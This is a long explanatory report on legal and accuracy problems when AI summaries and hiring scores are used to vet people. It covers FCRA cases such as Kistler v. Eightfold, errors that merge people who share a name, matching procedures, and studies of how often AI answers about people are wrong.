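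The FTC set out its position in 2012 in a case against Spokeo, a website that compiled profiles of people from online and offline sources. According to the FTC, Spokeo had marketed the profiles to recruiters and HR departments. In 2010 it changed its terms to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but it did nothing to stop existing customers from using the profiles to screen applicants. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle, so no court ruled on the FTC's position. The FTC took the same position in January 2013 against Filiquarian, which sold mobile apps for searching criminal records and also had a disclaimer.

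A company that enforces its disclaimer has a stronger argument that the FCRA does not apply to it. In Kidd v. Thomson Reuters (2019), Kidd had lost the chance of a job at a Georgia public health agency after a Thomson Reuters research database wrongly attributed a theft conviction to him. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that a business is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to furnish consumer reports. Thomson Reuters had made its subscribers agree not to use the database for purposes covered by the Act and had taken steps to see that they complied. Kidd therefore had no claim under the FCRA, even though an employer had used the information in a way the Act was meant to guard against.

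A chatbot company could rely on Kidd, but Thomson Reuters had a limited number of professional subscribers to supervise. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and its provider rarely knows who they work for. Surveys also suggest that employers now openly use AI to research applicants. A plaintiff could argue that a provider that knows this and keeps answering expects its output to influence hiring. Under the Second Circuit's test, knowing that some customers break the rules would probably not count as intending them to. Courts elsewhere could be less forgiving, especially if the provider could have detected requests to assess job applicants but chose not to.

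### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

In the most important current case, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which sells hiring software to employers, in the Superior Court in Contra Costa County, California, on 20 January 2026. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose job application went through Eightfold's evaluation tools. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. But the claim would succeed if Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the Act's procedures, even if its scores did not discriminate against anyone.

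The case concerns Eightfold's Match Score, which rates applicants from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, use the company's technical posts to describe how it works. A language model first compares the wording of the applicant's profile with the job description. The system then calculates features such as overlap in skills, the fit between past and advertised job titles, resemblance to people who have done well in the role, and the likelihood that the candidate would join such a company. A final model, which Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings, combines these features into a prediction. Recruiters can sort applicants by score, and the plaintiffs allege that employers often discard lower-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications.

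Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two jobs at PayPal on or around 17 December 2025 and got no interview. Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a post in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Both say they got no separate disclosure and no copy of any report. The complaint does not identify a false statement about either of them, and it makes many of its allegations about the data Eightfold held on them on "information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs suspect it but have not seen proof. This is understandable, because their grievance is that they could not see the reports, but it may cause them difficulty later.

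Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California, where it is number 3:26-cv-1768 (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). In April the company asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own HR systems and use internally to analyse information applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its reply, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and called the Act a lasting solution "just to a different problem" (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by about the end of that month, according to Epstein Becker Green. No later ruling appears to have been published.

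The plaintiffs' best argument is the wording of the Act. An agency need only assemble or evaluate information about people, "in whole or in part", and a prediction of how well someone will perform in a job plainly evaluates that person. Eightfold is a separate company from the employer, which pays it and uses the score in hiring. ZwillGen, a law firm otherwise doubtful about the claim, points out in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) that courts have sometimes treated evaluative and predictive reports as consumer reports, and that using an algorithm to produce a report does not in itself take it outside the Act. The plaintiffs can also cite the 1970 debates, in which a member of Congress worried about people's reputations depending on "a stolid and unthinking machine".

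Eightfold's best argument is that the employer evaluates applicants and Eightfold only provides the tool. Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association (2019) supports this argument. Mortgage lenders had assessed borrowers with software from the association, known as Fannie Mae, and the software had wrongly treated a couple's earlier short sale as a foreclosure. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in Eightfold's case, held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because it had supplied a tool with which lenders assembled and evaluated information themselves.

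Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, builds on the same idea by proposing that the court ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to somebody else, and who controlled the system, including what data went in and how long the results stayed on file. These questions are sensible, but Polenberg, a trial lawyer who represents businesses, is less convincing when he argues that an AI tool differs from a reporting agency because it produces output only when someone activates it. A traditional background-check company also produces a report only when an employer orders one. His comparison with database software is weak too, because a database stores an applicant's details without predicting whether the applicant will succeed.

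The case therefore depends heavily on where the data comes from, which the two sides dispute. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social-media profiles, location data and internet activity. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the company's reply that it does "not scrape social media and the like". Eightfold says it works with data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. The plaintiffs counter that its privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles. If Eightfold adds such material to an application, or reuses what a person submitted to a different employer, it is doing much more than running an employer's software. If it only compares a CV with a job description, Zabriskie seems to fit well.

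Training data is a harder question. Eightfold advertises that its AI draws on more than 1.5 billion data points about careers, so even a score based only on the applicant's CV reflects information about many other people. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency mainly responsible for interpreting the FCRA, took a broad view. Its circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores stated that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" if it collected consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it produced scores with data from public sources or its other customers. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications Associated with the Use of Workplace Tracking* (2024) described this as extending the definition to "untraditional" assemblers. The view on public sources and other customers' data follows fairly naturally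 from the Act. The view on training is harder to support, because the report concerns the applicant while the training data mostly concerns other people.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Epstein Becker Green notes that the withdrawal did not change the statute and that the circular never bound courts. The withdrawal still matters to whether Eightfold broke the law wilfully. The plaintiffs cite the circular as evidence that it did, but all the applications they date were made after the withdrawal. They have applied to Eightfold's customers since 2022 and 2023, so earlier applications may also count if the time limit for suing has not run out.

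Eightfold could also rely on the exclusion for a company's own "transactions or experiences" with the subject, which Epstein Becker Green lists among the questions for the court. This seems the weakest of its arguments, because the exclusion covers only reports that contain nothing else, and a score that compares an applicant with millions of other careers can hardly be limited to Eightfold's own dealings with that applicant. ZwillGen suggests another point in the company's favour, that applicants who supply most of the data control what data the algorithm receives. Applicants do control their CVs, but knowing what a CV says doesn't tell them whether the system has misread a job title in it.

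If the judge rejects Eightfold's motion, that will not establish that the company is a consumer reporting agency, because at this stage she has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. The dispute about data sources would still have to be settled with evidence. If the plaintiffs ultimately win, according to ZwillGen, vendors of similar scores could need certifications from employers, procedures for accuracy and a way to handle disputes, while employers would have to send the separate disclosure and obtain consent before scoring anyone. An employer that buys such scores could reasonably start doing this now, because a consent form costs much less than a class action.

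### Damages and the need for harm

Potential liability under the FCRA grows with the number of people affected. For a wilful violation, a plaintiff can recover actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. A vendor that wilfully scored 100,000 applicants without the required certifications could owe $10 million to $100 million in statutory damages alone. For a negligent violation, a plaintiff can recover only actual losses and legal costs, and few people can prove what a job they didn't get would have been worth. Kistler and Bhaumik also invoke California's law on investigative consumer reports, which guarantees at least $10,000 to someone who sues alone and wins. That minimum does not apply in a class action, which they have proposed. Two bills in the House of Representatives, H.R. 5775 and H.R. 8141, would change the FCRA, and anyone estimating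 a company's exposure should check their progress.

Wilful violations include reckless ones. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company is not reckless if it followed a reasonable reading of unclear wording, even if that reading is wrong. This may be Eightfold's best protection against a very large award. Even if a court decided that Eightfold is an agency, the company could still argue that its reading was reasonable, given the Zabriskie decision and the withdrawal of the circular.

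A plaintiff in a federal court must also have suffered concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the FCRA in Spokeo v. Robins (2016), a private suit against the same website. Robins said his profile wrongly described him as married with children, employed and holding a graduate degree. The Court held that a purely procedural violation was not enough and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which decided that errors of this kind could do real harm. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the inaccuracy.

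Kistler and Bhaumik can say that Eightfold sent their scores to employers, which makes their position more like that of the 1,853. But unlike those people, they so far cannot point to a false statement. They would have to persuade the judge that losing the chance to see and correct a report is itself a real injury. If she disagreed, she would normally have to send the case back to state court, and Eightfold would have gained little by moving it to federal court.

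State courts do not have to apply the federal rule requiring a concrete injury, and California's appeal courts disagree about whether to require something similar. In Limon v. Circle K Stores (2022), one court rejected a job applicant's FCRA claim over a defective disclosure form because the applicant had suffered no concrete injury. Another court followed Limon in Muha v. Experian (2024). In Chai v. Velocity Investments (2025), a third court allowed a claim for statutory damages without such an injury, though under a state law on debt buyers. A California trial judge faced with conflicting appeal decisions may choose between them, so the result could depend on the judge when applicants never saw their report and cannot point to an error in it.

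## Checking that the summary describes the right person

A gatekeeper has to know whom a statement is about before checking whether it is true. When a summary mistakenly merges two people, it can correctly report a real conviction that belongs to someone else, so looking up the conviction will seem to confirm it. To catch the error, someone has to compare identifying details in the source, such as a birth date or home town, with the subject's.

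### How two people become one

Suppose a letting agent asks a search system about an applicant called Daniel Reid, an invented name. The agent types only the name and perhaps a city, so the system has almost no information to distinguish one Daniel Reid from another. It finds a plumber's website, an amateur football report and a news story about a fraud trial. If nothing about the applicant is on the web, all three pages are about other people.

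Nothing in the pages shows that they are about the applicant, or even about the same person. The website identifies its Daniel Reid by trade, the match report by club and the news story by age and street. The extracts given to the language model may leave out even these details. A newspaper usually gives a defendant's full name, age and address once, near the top, and uses only the surname after that. An extract from further down may contain the court's sentence but no first name, which could explain why Ashley MacIsaac was confused with a man who shared only his surname.

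The model is then given a question about one person and several extracts that appear to answer it. It can write "Daniel Reid is a plumber who was convicted of fraud in 2019", which reads well and is consistent with every extract, even though the plumber and the convicted man are different people. Two different ages or towns would have revealed the mix-up, but a short summary tends to leave such details out.

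Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, trace the problem to training. A language model learns from text that carries no fixed identifier for the people or things it names. In their example, "Munich" is both a city and a film. A database can give each its own number, but a model has to infer which one is meant from the surrounding words.

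To address this, the researchers drew facts about 1.6 million people, places and other things out of OpenAI models and gave each person, place or thing an identifier and a short description. Whenever a name came up again, a model had to choose between an existing entry, a new entry and "Unsure". The researchers then checked 100 cases in which the system had assigned a repeated name to an existing entry, and 98 were correct. When the new name differed from the one on file, only 91 of 100 were correct, so people who go by a nickname or a former surname may face a higher risk of error. The 98% may overstate how well the system distinguishes people who share a name, because many names in such a sample probably have only one plausible owner, and a film is easier to tell from a city than one Daniel Reid from another.

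### Tests on people who share a name

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two mentions referred to the same person. The people came from the Mongol world, and their names survive in several languages and scripts. The main test had 108 pairs of mentions, half referring to the same person and half to different people. Each model judged the pairs from the names alone, then from short descriptions of what the historical sources report, and then from both together. It could also answer that a pair was ambiguous.

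Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers ran on their own equipment, judged 94.44% of the pairs correctly from the descriptions alone. Adding the names lowered its accuracy to 87.96%, raising the number of errors from 6 to 13. The names corrected three earlier mistakes but introduced ten new ones. The drop could be chance. If the names made no difference, a change at least this large in either direction would still occur about 9% of the time. The direction of the errors is more striking, because all 13 mistook two different people for one.

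In four of the 13 errors, the model answered "same" even though its own explanation mentioned a conflict, such as one in the dates or the person's office. Readers therefore can't assume that a match follows from the explanation beside it, even when the explanation is sensible.

When the four commercial models (three versions of GPT-5.6, plus Gemini 3.7 Flash) had both names and descriptions, they never mistook two different people for the same person. They were right on 99% to 100% of the pairs, and their only failures were two refusals to decide. Qwen treated all five pairs of different people with identical names as matches when it had only the names, but it told them all apart when it had the descriptions. In another test, the researchers attached descriptions of the wrong people and told the models they had done so. The GPT models mostly declined to decide. Gemini still gave a verdict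 on at least 93% of the pairs and was right about half the time.

Tests of a small model on historical data can show that a shared name sometimes outweighs good evidence that two people are different, but not how often a current search product merges living people. The names were unusual, the sample was small, and the researchers chose pairs with enough surviving evidence to settle whether they were the same person. They also asked that question directly, whereas someone who searches for "Daniel Reid" asks who he is, and the system may never compare one page's Daniel Reid with another's. The commercial models' scores suggest that they can make this comparison when they have the evidence, which is a good reason to build it into vetting products.

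A study of bank screening is closer to ordinary vetting. To guard against money laundering, banks look for adverse media, meaning published reports that link a customer to crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for a customer's name and reads the top ten results. A language model gives each page three scores from 0 to 1, for identity, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. It then combines the evidence into a final risk score.

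To check identity, the system has the model rate only its confidence that a page describes "a person named [NAME]", so a page about a namesake passes. If a teacher had the same name as a sanctioned arms dealer, all ten pages might be about the dealer, and each should still get the top identity score. The study reports no separate test of such cases. It does show that the system clearly separates notorious people from respectable ones. With three different models, people under US sanctions scored 0.73 to 0.86 on average, while a group of prolific computer scientists scored 0.015 to 0.029. But that comparison is weak evidence of how the system handles namesakes, because people who publish that much tend to fill the search results for their own names.

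Chernakov and colleagues warn that the system may confuse people who share a name, particularly a common one, and may fail to connect reports that spell one person's name differently. They intend the system to support human decisions, and they suggest adding a birth date or known affiliations to the search. These details will help only if a person or program then compares them with each page.

None of these three studies gives an error rate for living people who share a name. A vendor that claims a low error rate should be able to produce a test that includes innocent people who share names with offenders.

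### How much an identifier is worth

An identifier is useful to the extent that it rules out other people. The following example is illustrative. A criminal record exists under a name that 200 people share, the subject among them. Each of the 200 is equally likely to be the person on the record, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. If the record matches the subject on some further detail, the chance that it is the subject's is:

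P = 1 / (1 + (N − 1) × q)

N is the number of people with the subject's name, including the subject, and q is the chance that any one of the others matches the detail by coincidence. The subject certainly matches. When N is 200, an average of 199 × q other people also match.

If only the name is checked, everyone matches, so q is 1 and the chance is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If the birth year also matches, q is 1/50, which leaves about four other candidates on average and raises the chance to about 20%. Fifty years contain about 18,262 days, so a matching full birth date leaves an average of 0.011 other candidates and raises the chance to about 99%.

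The result depends heavily on how common the name is. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion for background-check companies, cites a study that found that names such as James Smith each belong to more than 30,000 people in the United States. The table applies the same formula to larger groups. The last column assumes that the person's home town is also known and that one in 100 people with the name lives there.

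| People with the name | Name alone | Name and birth year | Name and full birth date | Name, full birth date and town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 2.4% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 38% | 98% |

A record that matches a James Smith's name and full birth date is still more likely than not to be someone else's. Web sources often give less than a full birth date. A news story that gives a defendant's age narrows the search about as much as a birth year would, and US federal court rules generally let public filings show only the year of birth.

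Real cases break these assumptions in several ways. The 200 people are seldom equally likely to be the record's owner. If the offence took place in a town where the subject has never lived, the chance that the record is theirs is lower than the formula gives. Names also go in and out of fashion, so people who share a name may be close in age. If all 200 were born within the same ten years, a matching birth year would give only a 5% chance that the record is the subject's, and a matching full birth date would give 95%. Relatives such as a father and son can share both a name and an address, so a matching address does not distinguish the people a clerk is most likely to confuse.

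Clerks also mistype dates, and some companies accept near matches, which raises q. The formula also applies to only one record. A system that checks the records of 20 namesakes and keeps any with the right birth year has about a one-in-three chance of finding a coincidental match, even if the subject has no record.

The identifier must also come from the original source. If a language model has merged details about two people, it may put the subject's birth date in a paragraph about the offender's trial. That date would then match the application form even though the subject was not the person on trial.

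### Matching rules in conventional background checks

Background-check companies made this mistake long before they had language models. When Senator William Proxmire introduced an early version of the FCRA in 1968, he listed confusing two people with the same name among the errors it should address. The CFPB's opinion describes several later cases in which regulators objected to a company's matching rules. It also describes a stricter standard that the three national credit bureaus adopted after a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general.

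| Company | What a match required, according to the opinion |
|---|---|
| InfoTrack (2014) | Name only, for a sex offender registry |
| General Information Services (2015) | No middle name, unless the employer chose to supply one |
| RealPage (2018) | Exact surname; approximate first name, middle name and birth date |
| Sterling (2019) | In some cases, first and last name plus either a birth date or an address |
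| Equifax, Experian and TransUnion (from July 2017) | For public records in credit reports: name, address, and a birth date or Social Security number |

In the Sterling case, the CFPB alleged that matching records by name and birth date created "a heightened risk of false positives" for people with common names, as the calculation for James Smith would predict. This case is the most instructive for AI summaries because the matching rule sounds careful.

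In the 2021 opinion, the CFPB said that a consumer reporting agency breaches the FCRA's accuracy standard if it matches records to people by first and last name alone. It added that agencies may often need several more identifiers, and that it was not guaranteeing that any particular combination was enough. If a source contains only names, the agency has to find more details elsewhere or leave the record out. The CFPB reasoned that the risk of error was high and the burden of avoiding it relatively low.

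A vendor that matches on names will also tend to make more false matches for Hispanic applicants, even if its software never considers ethnicity, because their surnames are less varied. According to census research that the CFPB cites, 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic people in the United States, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white people. The same research found that surnames were similarly concentrated among Asian and Black people.

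The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, in the same notice in the Federal Register (2025) that withdrew its circular on algorithmic scores. The agency gave general reasons for withdrawing 67 documents, chiefly that it wanted less guidance and less enforcement, and did not argue that name-only matching is accurate. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

Private plaintiffs can still sue under the accuracy standard itself. In Cortez v. Trans Union (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against TransUnion for comparing only a consumer's name with a government sanctions list, even though its own files showed that the listed person was someone else. The company kept using similar software, which led to the Ramirez case. The Supreme Court limited who could sue in that case, but it did not approve the matching method. A vendor that matches on names alone now faces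 less risk from the CFPB than in 2021, but probably about the same risk of being sued by the people it reports on.

In a letter urging Congress to reject two bills that would limit FCRA liability, 38 consumer and advocacy groups (2026) describe the harm such errors can cause. The groups chose the worst examples they could find, and their accounts of the first two cases below are based on allegations in the plaintiffs' complaints.

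In Taylor v. Equifax, David Anthony Taylor, a military veteran, had approval in principle for a mortgage and had put his house up for sale. Equifax had mixed his credit file with that of David Allan Taylor, who had a different birth date and Social Security number. The other man's bad debts stopped the veteran from buying a new home after he had sold his old one. He disputed the errors several times over six months, but Equifax did not fix them. He spent months in a motel, could not find a flat that would accept his dogs, and had to have two of them put down. Equifax already had the identifiers that distinguished the two men, so collecting more identifiers would not have helped.

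In Cayler v. TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, a tenant-screening report falsely listed two convictions for indecency with a child against Cayler. The landlord rejected him and reconsidered only after he explained the error in person, then required six months' rent in advance, more than $18,000. The convictions most likely came from another person's record, though the letter does not identify whose. Cayler got the flat because he found out what the report contained and could persuade the landlord that it was wrong.

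A program could have caught the error in a third case, Ocasio v. CoreLogic Credco. The company's report on a consumer included her grandmother's accounts and listed two birth years, 1938 and 1987. A language model condensing that report into a paragraph about a woman with unpaid debts might well have left out both years, which were the only visible sign of the error.

### A procedure for matching a record to a subject

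The following procedure applies to any statement that could count against the subject, whether it comes from a gatekeeper's search overview or a vendor's court records.

1. Before searching, write down what is known about the subject from the subject: full name, middle and former names, birth date or year, places lived and occupation.
2. Open the original source and copy its identifying details. A sentence in the AI summary does not count as a source, and neither does a second article that repeats the first.
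3. Compare each detail and mark it as agreeing, conflicting or missing. A missing detail is not an agreement.
4. Accept the match if the full name and full birth date agree and nothing conflicts. For a common name, also require a middle name, an address from the right period or something equally specific.
5. If the source has no full birth date, require the name, the age or birth year and at least two unrelated details, such as a town and an employer.
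6. Reject the match if the birth date or another reliable detail conflicts, unless there is independent evidence of a clerical error. If the source offers nothing beyond a name, stop and treat the match as unresolved.

These thresholds are a judgement, and no regulator has approved them. In the example of 200 namesakes, matching the birth year, plus a town that one in 100 of them share, gives a probability of about 96% that the summary describes the right person. That may be enough to justify a closer look at a musician's unpaid debts, but it is too low to justify telling a community that someone is a sex offender, so the fifth step requires a further detail.

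Strict rules will miss some genuine records. A person may have been convicted under a former surname, or a court clerk may have entered the wrong birthday. An employer who then hires that person could put others at risk. It makes sense to search loosely, with spelling variants and former names, and to apply the strict rule before anything goes into a report. Chernakov and colleagues' system could work this way if it treated a high score as a reason to check identity.

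An unresolved match needs careful wording, because a reader may remember the accusation but not that the match was uncertain. In the Ramirez case, a car dealer would not have read TransUnion's alerts about "possible matches" as neutral. A better entry would be: "News report of 14 March 2019 under the same name. Age conflicts, town missing. Not attributed to the applicant." It should include a link, the date of the search and the name of whoever made the comparison. The person who decides about the applicant should not receive the allegation unless someone resolves the match.

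Software can follow the same rule. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a research tool that compiles profiles of experts from their public work. Before it gathers anything, the tool runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user chooses the right one, or, if the tool is running unattended, it stops and asks for a detail that distinguishes them. A search and a model call cost very little, so a screening vendor would struggle to argue that this check is too expensive.

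The check can fail for private individuals. If the only Daniel Reid with any online presence is the man convicted of fraud, the name will not look ambiguous. A vetting tool should therefore also stop when it can't connect a damaging page to the details the subject supplied. Quoting the page accurately is not enough because, as Kassis points out, finding a quotation in a source does not prove that the source is about the right person.

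### The cost in privacy

Better matching requires gatekeepers to hold more personal data. A name, birth date and Social Security number are most of what an identity thief needs, and a small promoter may keep them in an ordinary email account. A birth date also reveals the applicant's age, which is not supposed to influence the decision. Anyone who pastes these details into a chatbot also gives them to another company, and the chatbot may include them in its web searches.

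A gatekeeper can limit the damage by collecting only identifiers that the sources are likely to contain. News stories give ages, towns and occupations but almost never Social Security numbers, so a booker who asks for one takes on a risk for no benefit. Someone can also make the comparison outside the AI tool by opening the court record, checking it against the application form and writing down "birth date agrees" without copying the date.

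Deciding when to ask for a full birth date is harder. If a landlord asks only after finding a possible match, most applicants never have to give one. But people with common names will be asked more often, and the request may feel like an accusation. A reasonable compromise seems to be asking everyone for a middle name and birth year at the start, and for the full date only if a serious match is still unresolved. The landlord can delete the date once the match is settled.

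The other option is to use less information about people. After the credit bureaus tightened their matching rules in 2017, they removed public records that lacked the required identifiers, and from April 2018 their credit reports included no civil judgments or tax liens. A booker or landlord can likewise ignore a web page that can't be matched to the subject. Ignoring such a page is harder to accept when the job involves children, but the employer can order an official criminal record check, which is better than collecting birth dates to interpret search results.

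## Checking that what the summary says is true and complete

A summary of the right person can still contain false statements, or mislead even if every statement is true. A gatekeeper needs to know about both kinds of error because opening the linked page exposes only some errors.

### Five faults

An invented fact has no source. For example, the Chicago Sun-Times' reading list included a nonexistent novel by Isabel Allende. This is usually the easiest fault to catch, because anyone who looks for the source will find either nothing or a page that doesn't mention the claim.

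An AI summary can be wrong even when the source it links to is right, because the system can misread the page. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its 165 inductees, but the text above the link stated that there was no record of his induction. If a clinic got the same kind of answer about a nurse's registration, a qualified applicant would appear to be unregistered.

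A summary can also present an allegation as a finding, or an early step in a case as a later one. In November 2024, Apple's AI notification summaries shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". A short summary can easily drop phrases such as "allegedly" and "prosecutors said", which are common in court reports and essential to their legal meaning.

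A missing outcome is harder to spot because everything left in the summary may be true. For example, a summary may include the fact that a landlord sued the tenant but omit that the court later dismissed the case, or include a criminal charge against the applicant but omit the later acquittal.

Loaded wording changes the reader's impression without changing the facts. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama model summarised the same CV for a chief executive's job under two names. Under a name typical of Asian women, the applicant had "the ability to direct staff", while under a name typical of Black men, the applicant's strengths included "staff management". "Ability" suggests someone who might manage people, while "staff management" suggests someone who already has.

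### A missing outcome: Grant v. RentGrow

Andre Grant and a friend applied for a flat in October 2021. He wrote on the form that he had never been evicted and had court documents to prove it. According to *Grant v. RentGrow, Inc. et al* (2023), from the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, the letting company, Berkshire, then ordered a report from the screening vendor RentGrow. RentGrow bought its court data from a TransUnion subsidiary, which used LexisNexis to collect the records. The data showed a "Forcible Detainer", a landlord's suit to regain a property, dated 7 March 2017, but did not give the outcome.

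RentGrow's report added the word "Possession" to the entry beside the date 7 March, suggesting that Grant had lost his home. It gave the result "Decline" because Berkshire's criteria ruled out anyone with such a record in the past seven years. In fact, the landlord had sued on 14 February 2017, and the court had dismissed the case in Grant's favour on 7 March.

After Grant disputed the report, the TransUnion subsidiary corrected its data and RentGrow removed the case. The result changed to a conditional approval, and Berkshire offered him a flat. Berkshire's refusal letter had also mentioned his limited credit experience, but that evidently wasn't enough reason to reject him.

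In September 2023 the judge declined to rule for either side without a trial. He noted that the report never used the word "eviction" or mentioned a judgment, but he considered the entry misleading enough to affect a landlord's decision. RentGrow had compared samples from several suppliers before choosing this one, but it offered no evidence that it spot-checked the records it then received, so a jury could have found its procedures reasonable or unreasonable. The online docket, Justia's *Grant v. RentGrow, Inc. et al* (2021), shows that mediation failed in October 2023 and that the judge set a trial for 6 May 2024. No verdict appears to have been published.

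This didn't require a language model, but one could have made it worse. Given that entry, a model might well have written that Grant "was evicted in March 2017". Someone reading the entry itself could at least have noticed that it gave no outcome for a four-year-old case, which is a good reason to look for one.

The outcome of a case can also change after the verdict. In 2023 a landlord in Evansville, Indiana, turned down a man named Swafford after RentGrow reported convictions and a life sentence as current. A court had already overturned the convictions, and no charges remained. Someone who checked only the original verdict would have missed the error.

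### How often AI answers are wrong

In a widely reported test, the start-up Oumi found that Google's AI Overviews answered about 91% of questions correctly, but that 56% of the correct answers couldn't be verified from the linked pages. Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including ones that detect unsupported statements. At the New York Times' request, it put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Google replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3 between the two rounds, and The Star reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

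Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that Oumi could assess both the answer and the links in 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. In 630 of them (39%), the answer was correct and the linked passages supported every claim. In another 842, the answer was correct but at least one claim lacked support, so 57% of the correct overviews contained an unsupported claim.

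The reported 56% comes from a smaller comparison of 158 questions that Oumi could assess with both models. It is a share of all the overviews in that comparison, but The Star and The Decoder's *Google’s AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* present it as a share of the correct ones. That share would be about 60%. The error makes little practical difference, since 56% is close to the figure for the larger sample.

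Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it added something false. An overview that gave a musician's correct birth date could pass even if it also mentioned an imaginary divorce. Oumi also compared each claim with the passages that Google had linked to, and found support for 67% of 4,876 claims. A claim without support in those passages may still be true, and a reader who opened the whole page might find support further down.

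AI models did most of the judging, and Oumi's staff checked small samples by hand, including 25 accurate overviews. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb answers that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on Google's corrected version of the test. That deals with the errors, but Google is right that the test's questions are unlike ordinary searches, and they are also unlike a landlord's search for an applicant's name.

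Answers about the news contain more kinds of error. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

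The 45% is compatible with Oumi's 9% of wrong answers, because the journalists judged the whole answer and its sources. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for an audience. Assistants have been improving, and in the BBC's results the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, according to the EBU. The 20% is probably the most useful of these figures for vetting, because an outdated answer about a court case may omit the acquittal.

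Providers publish little about how their systems handle questions about people. The best-known figures are from April 2025, when OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, its own test of publicly available facts about people. Its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of the questions and the smaller o4-mini to 48%. The figure for the earlier o1 was 16%, so newer models were not always more accurate. Those models are now out of date, and no leading provider appears to have published a comparable figure for its current ones. Google reports a figure of 28% incorrect for Gemini 3 without web search, but that covers general questions, not questions about people.

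### Why a general rate does not fit a private individual

A system's error rate depends on how much it can find out about the subject, and on what it does when it can't find the answer. Leaving partly correct answers aside, the share of questions it gets wrong is:

E = (1 − k) × h

Here k is the share of questions that the system can answer correctly, and h is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 expert-level questions, measures something close to h. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on this measure. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

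Suppose a system can correctly answer 95% of questions about a famous musician but only 20% of those about a private tenant. At the lowest of these values for h, it would be wrong about the musician 2% of the time and the tenant 29%. At the highest, the rates would be 4% and 68%. The values of k (95% and 20%) are invented, and a provider may train its models to decline more often when someone asks about a private person. Even so, a system that is very reliable about celebrities could plausibly be very unreliable about almost everyone else.

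Web search helps only if there are good pages to find. For someone with few pages, a single bad one can determine the whole summary. The Star reports that Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post naming himself the winner of an imaginary hot-dog-eating contest. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating. Google dismissed most such examples as searches people wouldn't do. But people rarely search for a private individual's name either, so a blog post by a former partner with a grudge could distort that person's summary in the same way.

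The few pages that exist may also be one-sided. A local newspaper may report that a shop assistant appeared in court but never report the acquittal. A summary based only on that article can match its source perfectly and still omit the acquittal.

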